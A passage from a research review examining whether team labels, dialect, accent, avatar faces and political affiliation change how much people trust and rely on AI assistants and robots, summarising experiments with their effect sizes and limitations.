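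The replication tested politeness rather than teamwork, so it doesn't overturn the result for shared evaluation. It does give us reason not to assume that students today would react as students did in 1996. The reaction to modern assistants could be weaker or stronger, because a chatbot that holds a conversation is very unlike a desktop computer that displays prepared text.

### Robots on the team

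Robots allow researchers to measure behaviour that a desktop computer can't elicit, such as how close people choose to sit. *The impact of intergroup bias on trust and approach behaviour* (2017) describes two experiments with Nao, a small humanoid robot. In the first, researchers assigned people to a "robot group" or a "computer group" and had them play a visual tracking game with Nao as a partner. The researchers expected members of the robot group to sit closer to Nao and to accept its suggested answers more often.

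Group membership affected how people approached the robot but had no significant effect on how often they accepted its answers, which depended on the difficulty of the task. In the second experiment, everyone was in the robot group and the researchers varied how humanlike the robot's movements were. This also affected how people approached the robot but not how often they accepted its answers.

The groups were slightly less arbitrary than groups based on dot estimates. According to Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019), in *The black sheep effect*, the researchers created them by influencing what people believed about their own suitability for a human-robot team. Hearing that they are suited to working with robots gives people a small compliment and a reason to feel at ease beside one, and they might sit closer for that reason alone. Steain and colleagues also cite an experiment that marked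 groups by colour, in which people were more willing to interact with a robot from their own group, though willingness to interact with a robot is different from believing what it says.

Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, gave people and robots much more in common. In the experiment, 81 students at New Mexico State University came to the laboratory four at a time and formed two teams, each with two students and two robots. All of them, including the robots, wore red or blue armbands. For 45 of the students, the robots were Naos that greeted them in English. For the other 36, they were wheeled, disc-shaped machines that were built on the same body as a robot vacuum cleaner and only beeped.

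The teams competed to guess the prices of items such as couches and watches, and each team's answer was the average of its members' guesses. After every round, one member of the winning team assigned a blast of noise to each of the eight players. Fraune had told the students that the robots heard much as humans do and found the noise similarly unpleasant. Each student actually played alone against simulated players, and a program decided who won.

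Students gave softer blasts to their teammates than to their opponents, and softer blasts to humans than to robots. Team membership mattered more, so they gave softer blasts to robots on their own team than to humans on the other team. Fraune reports effect sizes as partial η², the share of variation an effect accounts for after excluding variation explained by the other effects in the analysis. It was 0.59 for team membership, 0.18 for whether the recipient was human or robot, and 0.24 for the preference for in-group robots over out-group humans.

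These are large effects, but the noise task forced students to treat players differently, even if they only slightly preferred their teammates. Each noise level could go to only one player, and the levels rose from 80 decibels in steps of five. Even students who chose the lowest levels available had to give someone 115 decibels, just below what their chart described as the threshold of pain. In the questionnaire, which allowed equal ratings, students liked in-group robots and out-group humans about equally (5.64 and 5.57 on a seven-point scale).

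Fraune deliberately averaged the guesses to make teammates interdependent, so the experiment cannot show what effect the armbands would have had alone or without a rival team. It also did not measure trust in a robot's judgement, because students never saw which teammate had made which guess. Students did rate teammates as more useful than opponents, and even rated humanoid robots on their own team as more useful than humans on the other team, without having seen any individual's performance. This hints that membership can affect beliefs about competence, though students may have rated teammates as more useful simply because they were playing on the same side.

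### Giving something to a machine and believing it

*Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents* (Sun, Xu and Xu, 2024) reports two experiments that come closer to measuring trust. One took place in a laboratory in China and the other online with a representative US sample, each with 160 people. Participants played the trust game, in which a player who sends money gains only if the other player returns enough of it. They trusted in-group AI agents more than out-group ones, and humanlike agents more than others. In the American study, a sense of emotional connection helped explain the difference.

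Both differences were statistically significant, but with samples of this size the effects could be anywhere from fairly small to large. The experiments are the clearest sign that group membership can raise trust in an AI agent when the person has something to lose. If a national or cultural cue made an agent part of the in-group, participants may have relied on associations that a label such as a blue armband doesn't have, and the experiments would then reveal less about the effect of labels alone.

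Another problem with these games is that a machine has no obvious use for money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed the instructions of more than 160 experiments on cooperation with machines and found that they differed drastically in what happened to the machine's earnings and what participants knew about it. In the paper's own experiment with 1,198 people, participants were much more generous and more inclined to return favours when they knew a person would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew nobody would. When they had no information, they showed only weak concern for the machine's payoff. Someone who sends money to an in-group AI may therefore be thinking of a person behind it.

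Zhuang and colleagues studied how people allocate points when the giver risks nothing and there are no group labels. Their 500 participants judged whether a cloud of dots contained more or fewer dots than a stated number. They then decided how many points to give another agent if it had made the same judgement and how many if it had made the opposite one. About half believed the agent was a person, and the rest believed it was an AI. Because prejudice against algorithms is common, the researchers expected participants to discriminate more against an AI that disagreed with them than against a human who did.

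Results in the AI and human conditions were almost the same. On the scale from −12 to 12, the average pull scores for the AI were 3.46 for favouritism against joint profit, 3.04 for favouritism against fairness and 1.26 for maximum difference against profit. The estimated difference between the AI and human conditions was 0.05 points, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.61. Participants' condition depended on the day they took part, which is a weaker safeguard than individual random assignment, but this seems unlikely to have hidden a large difference.

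People who were suspicious of AI also rewarded an AI for agreeing with them about as much as enthusiasts did. The three correlations between general trust in AI and favouring the matching one lay between −0.06 and zero, and with 251 people in the AI condition, a true correlation stronger than about 0.2 is unlikely. The researchers point out that questionnaires may miss unconscious attitudes. They also deliberately left vague what the AI would do with the money, so the caution from von Schenk and colleagues applies here too.

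Even a strong tendency to reward a matching AI would not show that people believed it, because the giver loses nothing if the recipient is incompetent. To trust a machine's advice, a person has to expect it to be right, and neither the noise blasts nor the dot experiment required that expectation. The Nao experiments measured both kinds of response, and only the one that didn't depend on the robot's accuracy changed with the group.

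### Trust that comes before membership

People may also come to see a machine as a teammate because they already trust it. Oberhofer (2025), in *I Trust You So You are Part of Our Team*, studied 18 teams of three people and a social robot. The results suggest that trust in the group encourages trust in the robot. People with more trust saw the robot's actions as better for the group, which strengthened their sense that the robot belonged.

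Eighteen teams are too few to establish a causal chain with this many steps, and trust is much harder to assign at random than a label. But the direction is plausible, because in most workplaces a newcomer becomes "one of us" after doing some useful work. If machines join groups in the same way, a survey that finds higher trust among people who call an assistant a teammate provides little evidence about the effect of the label.

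Some results from the experiments with robots are ambiguous in the same way. In Fraune's study, students who felt more like a group with their robot teammates gave them softer noise blasts (r = −0.26), as did those who found them more useful (r = −0.33). Feeling like a group may have led students to find the robots useful, or the reverse, or both may have come from liking robots.

Because the blue team experiment used random assignment, Nass and colleagues could conclude that shared evaluation caused both team feeling and conformity. The design does not establish their explanation that team feeling caused the conformity. A student whose evaluation is tied to a computer's has practical reasons to take its suggestions seriously and perhaps to avoid open disagreement, and might do so without feeling part of a team.

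### Machines as an out-group

People may also regard every machine as an outsider, which could make a team label less effective. Adding a machine can even weaken the team. In *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020), two samples of about 1,000 Americans each imagined joining a work team at a new job, and they identified with the team less when it included a robot. *Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming* reports a laboratory experiment in which 67 pairs of people completed a task and then received a third teammate. Cohesion and identification with the team were lower when the newcomer was an AI than when it was a person. On this evidence, a company that calls its software a teammate could make the team's members identify with it less.

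Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured how believing a player is a machine changes the way people treat it. In groups of three, 2,234 people bargained over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but some were labelled as AI on their opponents' screens. In groups with both labels, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round (d = 0.44).

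Players did not know their own label, so presumably they all thought of themselves as human, and they all favoured humans. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. Players labelled AI offered 3.2 and 2.6. The gap in earnings was nearly twice as large when most of the group appeared human as when most of it appeared to be AI. It did not change noticeably over ten rounds.

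For some groups, the instructions described the AI players as acting on behalf of a person. This made little difference to the gap, although Godazgar and colleagues could not quite rule out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The result seems at odds with the finding that people are more generous to machines when a person receives the earnings. The difference may arise because generosity matters less when players compete for shares of a fixed total.

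People may discriminate against machines for reasons other than group loyalty. They may feel less guilty about short-changing a machine, or expect it to accept less. In Fraune's noise-blast experiment, students gave robot teammates softer blasts than robot opponents, but they gave humans softer blasts than robots by about the same margin among teammates as among opponents. This suggests that the gap between humans and robots had some cause other than team membership.

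Another shared group membership might offset that disadvantage. de Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, had 945 people in the United States and Japan play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer script with a virtual face. They told some participants that the opponent was another person and others that it was an autonomous machine. When the face was typical of the other country, participants cooperated 41% of the time if told the opponent was human and 34% if told it was a machine. When the face was typical of their own country, the two rates did not differ significantly.

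de Melo and Terada conclude that people treat machines as an out-group by default and that a sign of shared culture can cancel the bias. The evidence for the second claim is thinner than it looks. They analysed the two kinds of pairing separately, and a gap can be significant in one analysis and not in the other without differing reliably between them. They also note that when the faces showed no emotion, participants tended to cooperate more with humans from the other culture than with humans from their own. That would narrow the gap in same-culture pairings even if nobody treated the machine any better.

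A partner's behaviour can matter more than the group it belongs to. In the same experiment, the cooperation rate was about 45% when the partner's emotional expressions suggested a wish to cooperate and 29% when they suggested a wish to exploit the participant. When a machine had a face from the other culture but showed cooperative expressions, participants cooperated with it about as much as with a human.

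Conversation can have a similar effect. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the "machine penalty". *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes games in which participants exchanged messages with their partners before each decision. The partners were either people or AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and participants knew which they had. Participants cooperated with fair agents as much as with people, but less with selfish agents and with agents that cooperated almost all the time. An earlier version of the study, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), reports 1,152 participants.

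The boundary can also stop mattering when people cannot see what the machine does. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) grouped three people with a program, which they described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player had 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.375 tokens for each one contributed, although the group gained. Players saw the group's total but not individual contributions.

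The description of the fourth player made no significant difference to what the 236 participants contributed. Mutzner and colleagues then tested whether the effect was small enough to ignore, which Nass and colleagues had not done. They set the limit at five tokens in either direction, about 0.24 standard deviations, and found that the effect lay within it. They had not registered this limit in advance, which weakens the test a little. Their explanation is that participants could not reward or punish the AI specifically and could respond only to the group's behaviour.

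Most of this research concerns how people share money with machines. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, studied agreement with a machine's reasoning, which is closer to trust in advice. Participants read answers to moral and practical dilemmas, some written by people and some by older GPT-3.5 models, and guessed who had written each one. They agreed less with answers they attributed to AI, whoever the real author was. The study did not assign these beliefs at random, so the result could reflect distrust of an outsider, but participants may also have decided that an answer came from an AI because they disagreed with it.

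### What a label does and what a shared outcome adds

A label alone seems to change how people behave around a machine more readily than how much they believe it. People sit closer to a robot from their own group and are more willing to interact with it. Nass and colleagues and the Nao researchers both measured whether people accepted a machine's answers, and neither found a significant effect of the group. The main evidence on the other side is that Sun and colleagues found higher trust in AI from the in-group, but they used the trust game, which reveals little about trust in a machine's answers.

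Interdependence seems to have a larger effect than the label. In the one experiment that varied the two separately, interdependence raised conformity by d = 0.88. That estimate is as imprecise as those for the label (95% interval about 0.34 to 1.41), and small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. The students also could not check the computer's claims about deserts. When checking is possible, a person whose evaluation depends on a machine has a reason to examine its work more closely, so a shared outcome could reduce errors instead of spreading them.

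Nass and colleagues noted that people who use a computer for a task nearly always depend on its performance, so a designer only needs to draw attention to the interdependence that already exists. An assistant that tells an employee "we'll both be judged on this report" may therefore gain more influence than one that displays the company's logo, even if it is no more accurate.

New experiments are starting to separate favouritism from beliefs about performance. Chen, Shan and Yang (2026) registered such an experiment in January, titled *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence*. Participants act as employers and choose between types of worker at varying prices. Because productivity stays fixed, their choices should show how much efficiency they will give up to hire a member of their own group, and whether they do so for AI.

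Hiring is still different from accepting an answer, so a direct test would repeat the blue team design with an assistant that is sometimes wrong and count how many of its errors people accept. About 300 participants would give a good chance of detecting a label effect of d = 0.32. Researchers would need about 1,200 to test whether the label has a larger effect when the outcome is shared than when it isn't, assuming the difference between those effects is also 0.32.

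## Dialect, accent and appearance

Speech can reveal group membership without an announcement, whereas students in the blue team experiment knew which side the computer was on only because the researchers told them. An accent is a way of pronouncing words, while a dialect also has its own vocabulary and grammar. Both give listeners clues to where a speaker comes from, and often to their class or ethnicity. *Ick bin een Berlina* (Kühne, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people sort others into groups by accent or dialect more consistently than by gender or ethnicity. A convincing accent is also hard for a person to fake, which makes it better evidence of a shared background than a badge. A machine's accent is not evidence of a shared background, because a developer can give a machine any accent.

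Kühne and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which listeners took a dialect as a sign of lower intelligence and social class, while standard varieties usually have more prestige. Users might therefore have more trust in the goodwill of a chatbot that speaks their dialect, but less in its competence.

### The case for matching the user

The similarity-attraction hypothesis holds that people are drawn to others who resemble them in attitudes, values or personality. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) traces the idea to social psychology and adds that perceived similarity makes people feel understood. The hypothesis doesn't require groups, since a quiet person may like a quiet computer. For dialect, though, both it and social identity theory predict that users will trust a system more if it speaks as they do. An experiment that changes only a system's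 dialect therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Some early results supported the prediction. In *What's in an accent?* (2019), Swedish and American participants listened to tourist information about New York and Stockholm in a synthesised voice with a Swedish or American accent. They rated the information as more valuable and likeable when the accent matched their own, whichever city it described. Americans have no obvious reason to think an American knows more about Stockholm than a Swede does, so the participants were probably not judging expertise.

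But people can like a similar system without being influenced by it. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* summarises another experiment in which dominant people preferred a dominant system and submissive people a submissive one, yet matching the person's personality did not make either system more persuasive.

In a survey of more than 500 British people about the accent they would like a robot to have, only about 4% chose their own, while 37% chose Standard Southern British English, according to Kühne and colleagues. *The impact of mixed-cultural speech on the stereotypical perception* notes that an Irish accent came second. Imagining a robot's voice is different from hearing one, so the survey is weak evidence about trust, but it suggests that people weigh similarity against other preferences.

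### African American English and Queer slang

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people rely more on a model that uses their own dialect. The researchers ran the same experiment separately with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, all living in the United States. African American English, which many Black Americans speak, has its own grammar and pronunciation. Queer slang is a looser set of words and phrases common among LGBTQ+ people, a good deal of which comes from African American English.

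Each participant watched two short videos full of easily missed details, one of people passing basketballs and the other of a card trick. After each video they faced ten questions that other people had rated as difficult, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. A model using standard American English offered help with one video, and a model using the participant's dialect with the other. The order varied between participants.

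Participants saw only the opening words of the model's response, not the answer itself. The standard version might begin "Of course, I think it's…" and the African American English version "Fa sho, I feel like it's…". Participants then chose between using the model's response and answering alone. The researchers told them they would gain points for accepting a right response, lose points for accepting a wrong one and get nothing for answering alone, but did not actually calculate any scores. If the gains and losses were equal, someone who cared only about points would accept whenever they thought the model was more likely to be right than wrong.

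Speakers of African American English accepted 72.0% of the standard-English model's suggestions and 68.4% of the dialect model's. For queer slang speakers, the figures were 71.2% and 68.7%. The table gives the standard-English model's advantage on each measure as Cohen's d. A negative value means the dialect model scored higher, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
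|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.12* | 0.08 |
| Trust | 0.19* | −0.03 |
| Satisfaction | 0.20* | 0.07 |
| Lack of frustration | 0.22* | 0.25* |
| Social presence | −0.06 | −0.23* |
| Share who preferred the standard model | 70%* | 50% |

The paper's abstract reports that both groups relied more on the standard-English model, but the difference among Queer slang speakers could easily be chance (p = 0.085). The results also don't establish that dialect affects reliance in one group and not the other, because the 95% intervals implied by the published figures overlap almost entirely (about 0.3 to 6.8 percentage points for African American English speakers and −0.3 to 5.3 for Queer slang speakers). The two groups differ much more clearly in trust.

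Social presence is the sense of being connected with the system one is using. Queer slang speakers felt more of it with the slang model, but they did not trust that model more or accept more of its suggestions. Trust was modestly correlated with reliance in both groups (between 0.26 and 0.39).

Most AI systems use standard English by default, so the standard-English model was close to a condition with no group cue. On this reading, the African American English model had a negative in-group gain. This reading is uncertain because some participants may have heard standard English as the speech of White Americans rather than as neutral.

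The experiment has other limits. Participants could not ask the model anything, because the researchers had prepared every suggestion in advance. The main analysis also covered only the 399 speakers of African American English and 406 speakers of Queer slang who recognised that the dialect model was using their dialect. This makes sense for studying reactions to a cue that people notice, but it may have excluded some of the participants who found the imitation least convincing. Participants also saw no answers, so there was no way to tell whether relying less on the dialect model would have led them to miss fewer errors or to ignore more good advice.

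### Why the dialect backfired

Basoah and colleagues mainly blame the model's failure to use African American English naturally and respectfully. Some participants agreed. One wrote that the dialect model "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another objected to an AI talking this way, particularly if its programmer wasn't Black.

The phrases make this complaint easy to understand. GPT-4 translated them from standard English, and the people who confirmed that they sounded like African American English could come from any background. One of the ten phrases, "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be…", introduced the colour of the woman's watch. In African American English, this use of "be" normally indicates something habitual, as in "She be working late", so it seems wrong for a single fact about a video.

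But perceived mockery probably isn't the whole explanation. Only 1.4% of comments from African American English speakers described the dialect model as disrespectful, while 3.4% called it unnatural and 2.6% treated it as a joke. Queer slang speakers complained more, with 5.3% of their comments describing the slang as disrespectful and 7.0% as exaggerated. One said that the slang model sounded like "a straight person attempting to write a gay person speaking". Yet these participants trusted the slang model as much as the standard one. Enjoyment may have made up for the offence, since 32% of their comments expressed positive feelings about the slang ("I enjoy being called diva!", wrote one), compared with 4% of African American English speakers' comments about their dialect model.

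African American English speakers more often praised the standard model for being clear (15.6% of comments) or formal (11.6%). The prestige of standard English could explain both themes. One participant said that the standard model sounded "like an intelligent being" while the other sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English". The comments don't show how much the dialect hindered understanding, because the clarity category also included remarks that the model seemed educated or confident. All the participants had reported using African American English, but it is mostly spoken, and people may find it slower to read in unfamiliar spellings.

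People may also expect an AI to sound a certain way. One African American English speaker thought the standard model sounded "normal and like an actual AI", and a Queer slang speaker wrote, "I don't want robots talking like humans." If this expectation comes mainly from habit, the preference for standard English should weaken as people use more systems that speak in other ways. No participant in this experiment used the dialect model long enough to test this.

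The translations may also have made the African American English model sound less confident. They changed "I'm fairly certain it's" to "kinda certain it's", for example, and "I believe it's" to "think it's". The Queer slang versions changed the greeting but kept the expression of confidence, as in "Hi henny, I'm fairly certain it's" for "Hi friend, I'm fairly certain it's". People deciding whether to accept an answer they can't see have little information besides how confident the model sounds. Some of the reduction in reliance among African American English speakers may therefore have come from the less confident wording rather than from group membership.

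The comments support clarity and formality as explanations more than they support insult. But they are not strong evidence, because people often don't know why they prefer something, and the experiment did not vary any of these causes separately.

### Written dialect and spoken accent

A voice can reveal a speaker's group without any unusual spelling. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) compared written and spoken chatbots using 100 conversations in settings such as healthcare, education and shopping. Three language models rewrote the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy African American English. Twelve university students who regularly used the dialect then rated the written conversations. The standard-English version scored best on every trait, with large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for its role, and the heavy versions generally scored worst.

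For the spoken chatbots, Finch and colleagues generated an African American voice from a short interview recording, and eight students rated the results. When this voice read standard English, the students rated it higher than a standard American voice on several measures, including similarity to themselves, suitability for the role and willingness to use the chatbot. Adding a little dialect still raised warmth ratings, but heavy dialect again lowered most scores.

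These students did not dislike the African American voice, so they seem to have objected to the written imitation of the dialect rather than to any machine that seemed to belong to their group. The heavy versions differed from the others mostly in their phonetic spellings, which averaged more than three per turn, and Finch and colleagues think these made the dialect look exaggerated and offensive. Some raters also noticed that the chatbots tended to write like young men, although the researchers had asked for the language of a middle-aged woman.

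The voice result also counts against a simple version of the prestige explanation, in which any nonstandard speech lowers people's opinion of a system. But the words were standard, and the prestige of standard English may depend more on grammar and vocabulary than on accent. Each accent also came from a single recording, so the students may just have liked one speaker's voice. The raters were few and all judged conversations between other parties, so the study is more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them.

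A larger study suggests that imitating a dialect does not always seem like mockery. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 228 Black Americans to judge passages by people and by language models without telling them which were which. They rated whether each passage sounded like someone making fun of Black Americans' speech, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Real interview speech averaged −0.88, and three models' continuations of the interviews averaged between −0.74 and −0.46. The clearest failure was Llama 3's imitation of Twitter posts, which scored 0.14, compared with −0.79 for real posts.

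On average, the annotators did not find most of the imitations mocking, and for most they disagreed that they would be offended if a chatbot said the same thing. But they were reading continuations of another person's speech, and might have felt differently if a machine had suddenly addressed them in that style. The models also had real examples of African American English to copy, which improves imitation.

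Authenticity is hard to judge because a model can overuse some features of a dialect while underusing others. In Sandoval and colleagues' study, annotators rated features of African American English as stronger in GPT-4o mini's continuations (1.18) than in the real interviews (0.18). *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to underuse the dialect's grammar and produced stereotyped, though very positive, portrayals of its speakers. The two findings are compatible if models rely on spellings, catchphrases and stock themes that readers notice at once, but neglect grammar whose absence only a speaker or a linguist would notice.

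Training may contribute to the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are biased against African American English in favour of what the paper calls White Mainstream English. A language model trained on these scores gets little reward for writing African American English well.

### Regional dialects in Germany

Experiments with German dialects avoid the history of racial mockery that surrounds imitations of African American English. In *Talking like one of us*, Sievers and Russwinkel (2024) had 17 people in northern Germany talk with Pepper, a humanoid robot, about the same topics once in standard German and once in Low German, a regional language. Participants rated the robot as warmer in Low German (3.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.44), but average competence ratings were almost identical (3.70 and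 3.72).

This resembles the reaction to the "American" and "Chinese" chatbots, where the label affected how much goodwill people attributed to the system but not how competent it seemed. Still, Low German was not really the participants' own way of speaking. Only seven said they knew it well, and everyone had to answer in standard German because the robot understood nothing else. Sievers and Russwinkel suggest that some participants associated Low German with their grandparents, so the extra warmth may have come from nostalgia rather than a sense that the robot belonged to their group. The study did not measure trust or reliance.

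Kühne and colleagues measured trust in Nao, the small humanoid robot from the earlier team experiments. Their 120 participants, recruited through the University of Potsdam, watched a 31-second video of Nao describing a painting by Picasso. The same man had recorded the speech in standard German and in the Berlin dialect. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.72 for standard German and 4.59 for the dialect, but the difference was not significant. Competence ratings also hardly differed.

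Among people who heard the robot speak dialect, trust was 0.27 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of self-rated proficiency in the dialect (β = 0.27). This fits similarity-attraction, but the result lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for age, gender, length of residence in Berlin and the device used to watch the video. Similarity-attraction also predicts that proficiency matters more for trust in the dialect robot than in the standard one, but the difference between the two slopes is less than one standard error.

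*The impact of mixed-cultural speech on the stereotypical perception* reports a similar pattern in an earlier German experiment. Participants rated a robot as more competent when it spoke standard German than when it spoke the regional dialect. But the more they spoke the dialect themselves, the higher they rated the dialect-speaking robot's competence, likeability and social skills. This suggests that the prestige of standard speech and the appeal of one's own dialect can both influence listeners. An average across all listeners might therefore show little effect even if some reacted well and others badly.

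### Accents in a group of teachers

Accents may also change what kind of thing people think an AI is. In *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*, Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026) had 33 teachers work in groups of three with Phoenix, a voice assistant that took part as a peer, to rank items for surviving a shipwreck. Phoenix used the same model and instructions in every group but had a British, Indian or African American voice. Most of the teachers were White and worked in the United States, so the experiment did not test whether a matching accent helps.

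Questionnaires showed no significant differences in how competent, polite or distinctive Phoenix seemed, but the teachers' drawings of it differed by voice. Nine of the ten who heard the British voice drew Phoenix as a piece of technology, while 12 of the 17 who heard one of the other voices drew a person. In two further groups, a technical fault left Phoenix without a voice, and five of the six teachers in those groups also drew technology. Perhaps the British accent matched the teachers' idea of how machines talk, since films and commercial voice assistants often use it.

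Videos of three groups suggest that these ideas affected trust. One group treated British Phoenix as an information source, and another gradually accepted Indian Phoenix as a contributor after it made useful suggestions. A third came to treat African American Phoenix as an authority on their final ranking, but lost confidence when it repeatedly misremembered their decisions, and one teacher called it "a bunch of thinking rocks".

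The third group could have been reacting to Phoenix's mistakes rather than its accent. With only one detailed case for each voice, there is no way to tell. Each accent also had a different facilitator, and the groups' conversations developed differently. The drawings are a reason to study whether accent affects how forgiving people are of errors, but they don't show that it does.

### Faces in a job interview

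An AI system can indicate group membership through a face, without imitating anyone's speech. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), a photorealistic avatar interviewed 215 people in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States for an imaginary customer-support job. The avatar ran on GPT-4o mini and could ask follow-up questions. It appeared as a Black or White man or woman, with the same voice settings throughout. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an avatar that matched their race, gender, both or neither.

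After about three minutes of conversation, participants rated their trust in the avatar interviewing them. The avatar then rejected them all with the same scripted message, and participants rated how fair the decision was and whether their own ethnicity or gender had influenced it.

Matching made no detectable difference to trust. Average scores in all four conditions were between 5.44 and 5.53 on a seven-point scale. Lau and colleagues suggest that the avatar's professional manner and natural conversation may have outweighed the cue. An experiment of this size would probably have detected a large benefit from matching, but could easily have missed a small one, such as d = 0.2.

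The avatar's race did affect participants' responses, in a way that neither similarity-attraction nor social identity theory predicts. Participants trusted a Black avatar's competence and reliability slightly more than a White avatar's (5.64 against 5.28), and they were more willing to have another AI interview after meeting a Black avatar. There was no sign that this depended on the participant's own race. The experiment did not investigate why.

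Participants were more suspicious of a rejection when the avatar was of another race. Their average rating of whether their ethnicity had influenced their treatment was 2.19 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.82 when the races matched. Both averages are below the midpoint, so most people did not think they had been discriminated against. A rejection gives people a reason to look for bias that ordinary advice doesn't, and candidates may know that employers often discriminate by race. The result is therefore better evidence of how people explain a bad outcome than of whether they would accept an AI's answer.

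Participants who matched the avatar on only race or only gender gave the lowest ratings for the fairness of the outcome (2.62 and 2.64), while those who matched on both or neither gave about 2.9. This is odd, because sharing one characteristic should be better than sharing none. Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed cues prompt closer scrutiny. The finding may also be due to chance, since they tested many outcome measures and the evidence for this one is not strong (p = 0.03).

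### A dialect the user chose and one the system assumed

Matching a user's dialect looks most promising when the user speaks it well and hears it in a convincing voice, in a setting where they would normally use it. Even then, the clearest gains are in warmth and liking. Matching a face did not measurably increase trust in an interviewer that people already trusted. The clearest failures involve written dialect, especially when it is exaggerated or when the user only wants a factual answer. No single experiment has varied all these conditions, so any prediction about a new dialect or product would be a guess.

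Who chooses the dialect may also matter. In Basoah and colleagues' experiment, the model used African American English or Queer slang from its first suggestion, without participants asking for it. An ordinary user might then wonder what the system had inferred about them and how. If the user asks for the dialect, they don't have this worry, and the imitation is also less presumptuous.

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which dialect they would want an AI system to use in various situations. Most either preferred standard English or wanted to decide for themselves when the system switched to African American English. Their preference for standard English was especially strong for email, and they were more open to automatic dialect matching in text messages. A rule against imitating a user's dialect unless asked would fit these preferences better than a ban on dialect.

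Automatic matching would also give many people a version they like less. Basoah and colleagues found that 70% of African American English speakers and about half of Queer slang speakers preferred the standard model. If users could choose, each could have the version they preferred.

However, letting users choose a dialect may have a drawback. In both groups, participants accepted about 73% of suggestions from the model they preferred and 67% from the other one (d = 0.20 and 0.21), a larger difference than the dialect itself made. Participants stated their preference only after the task, so some may have preferred a model because they had already relied on it. But if preference does increase reliance, letting users choose a dialect could, like a warm tone, lead them to accept more of a system's answers without making those answers more accurate.

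## Political affiliation

Unlike a dialect, a political affiliation implies opinions. People who find out that a chatbot is conservative learn which side it seems to be on, and they can also guess what it will say about taxes or abortion. This makes it especially hard to tell whether they are responding to the group or to the opinions. Of the group cues researchers have tried so far, political affiliation has the most consistent effect on how much people say they trust an AI system.

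### How people came to see chatbots as partisan

Political bias in generative AI first drew wide attention when Google's chatbot Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis and of America's founders, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. Conservatives blamed a "woke" agenda in the technology industry. In July 2025 the White House issued an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which aims to limit federal purchases to models that show "ideological neutrality". Liberals object to technology executives' efforts to please the Trump administration and, as DiGiuseppe and Robison describe, to the industry's growing campaign donations, which have inspired a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers.

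Brookings tested seven chatbots in late 2025 with two quizzes that place people on a political scale. Most of the mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved to the right on one quiz since an earlier test, but the other quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, built by the conservative social network Gab, was the most conservative on both, though its answers to 42.5% of the questions changed when Brookings repeated them. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited only a handful of conservative outlets but scored left of centre on both quizzes.

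A chatbot's brand can therefore suggest a different political leaning than its answers do. The quizzes are a crude measure of those answers, and Hall, a researcher quoted by Stanford's Graduate School of Business, objects that they don't really mimic how people use chatbots.

Trust depends on which political side users think a chatbot is on. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong view of ChatGPT's politics around the start of 2026, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. An unlabelled chatbot is therefore a reasonable condition without a political cue, at least for now and especially for Democrats.

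### Trust in a like-minded chatbot

The largest set of experiments on political trust is *When AI is (not) in your camp*. In three of its five studies, people trusted a chatbot more when its perceived ideology fit their own, which the researchers call the ideological fit effect. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables is explained by a third, suggested that people trusted these chatbots more because they saw them as similar to themselves.

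Mediation analyses often get the direction of causation wrong. Someone who already likes a chatbot may decide that it must think as they do. The other two studies dealt with this problem by manipulating perceived similarity directly, which raised both trust and intention to use the chatbot. This is good evidence that similarity causes trust, but weaker evidence about the effect of group membership, because people can like hearing their own opinions from anyone.

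The last study included a task with real donations. The chatbot's recommendation seemed to influence what participants did when they did not know the charity. That is plausible, since people with no opinion of a charity have more use for advice. But the analysis was exploratory and covered only part of the sample, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

People may also trust a like-minded AI system with other sensitive work because they treat political alignment as a sign of objectivity. Messer (2025) proposes this explanation in *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?*, which reports three experiments with 513 people who saw politically biased text or images. Those who thought the bias matched their own politics accepted the AI more and relied on it more. They were also more willing to give it access to sensitive phone functions and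 to support its use in social media moderation and loan approval, even though a system's political views are very weak evidence of how well it would judge a loan application.

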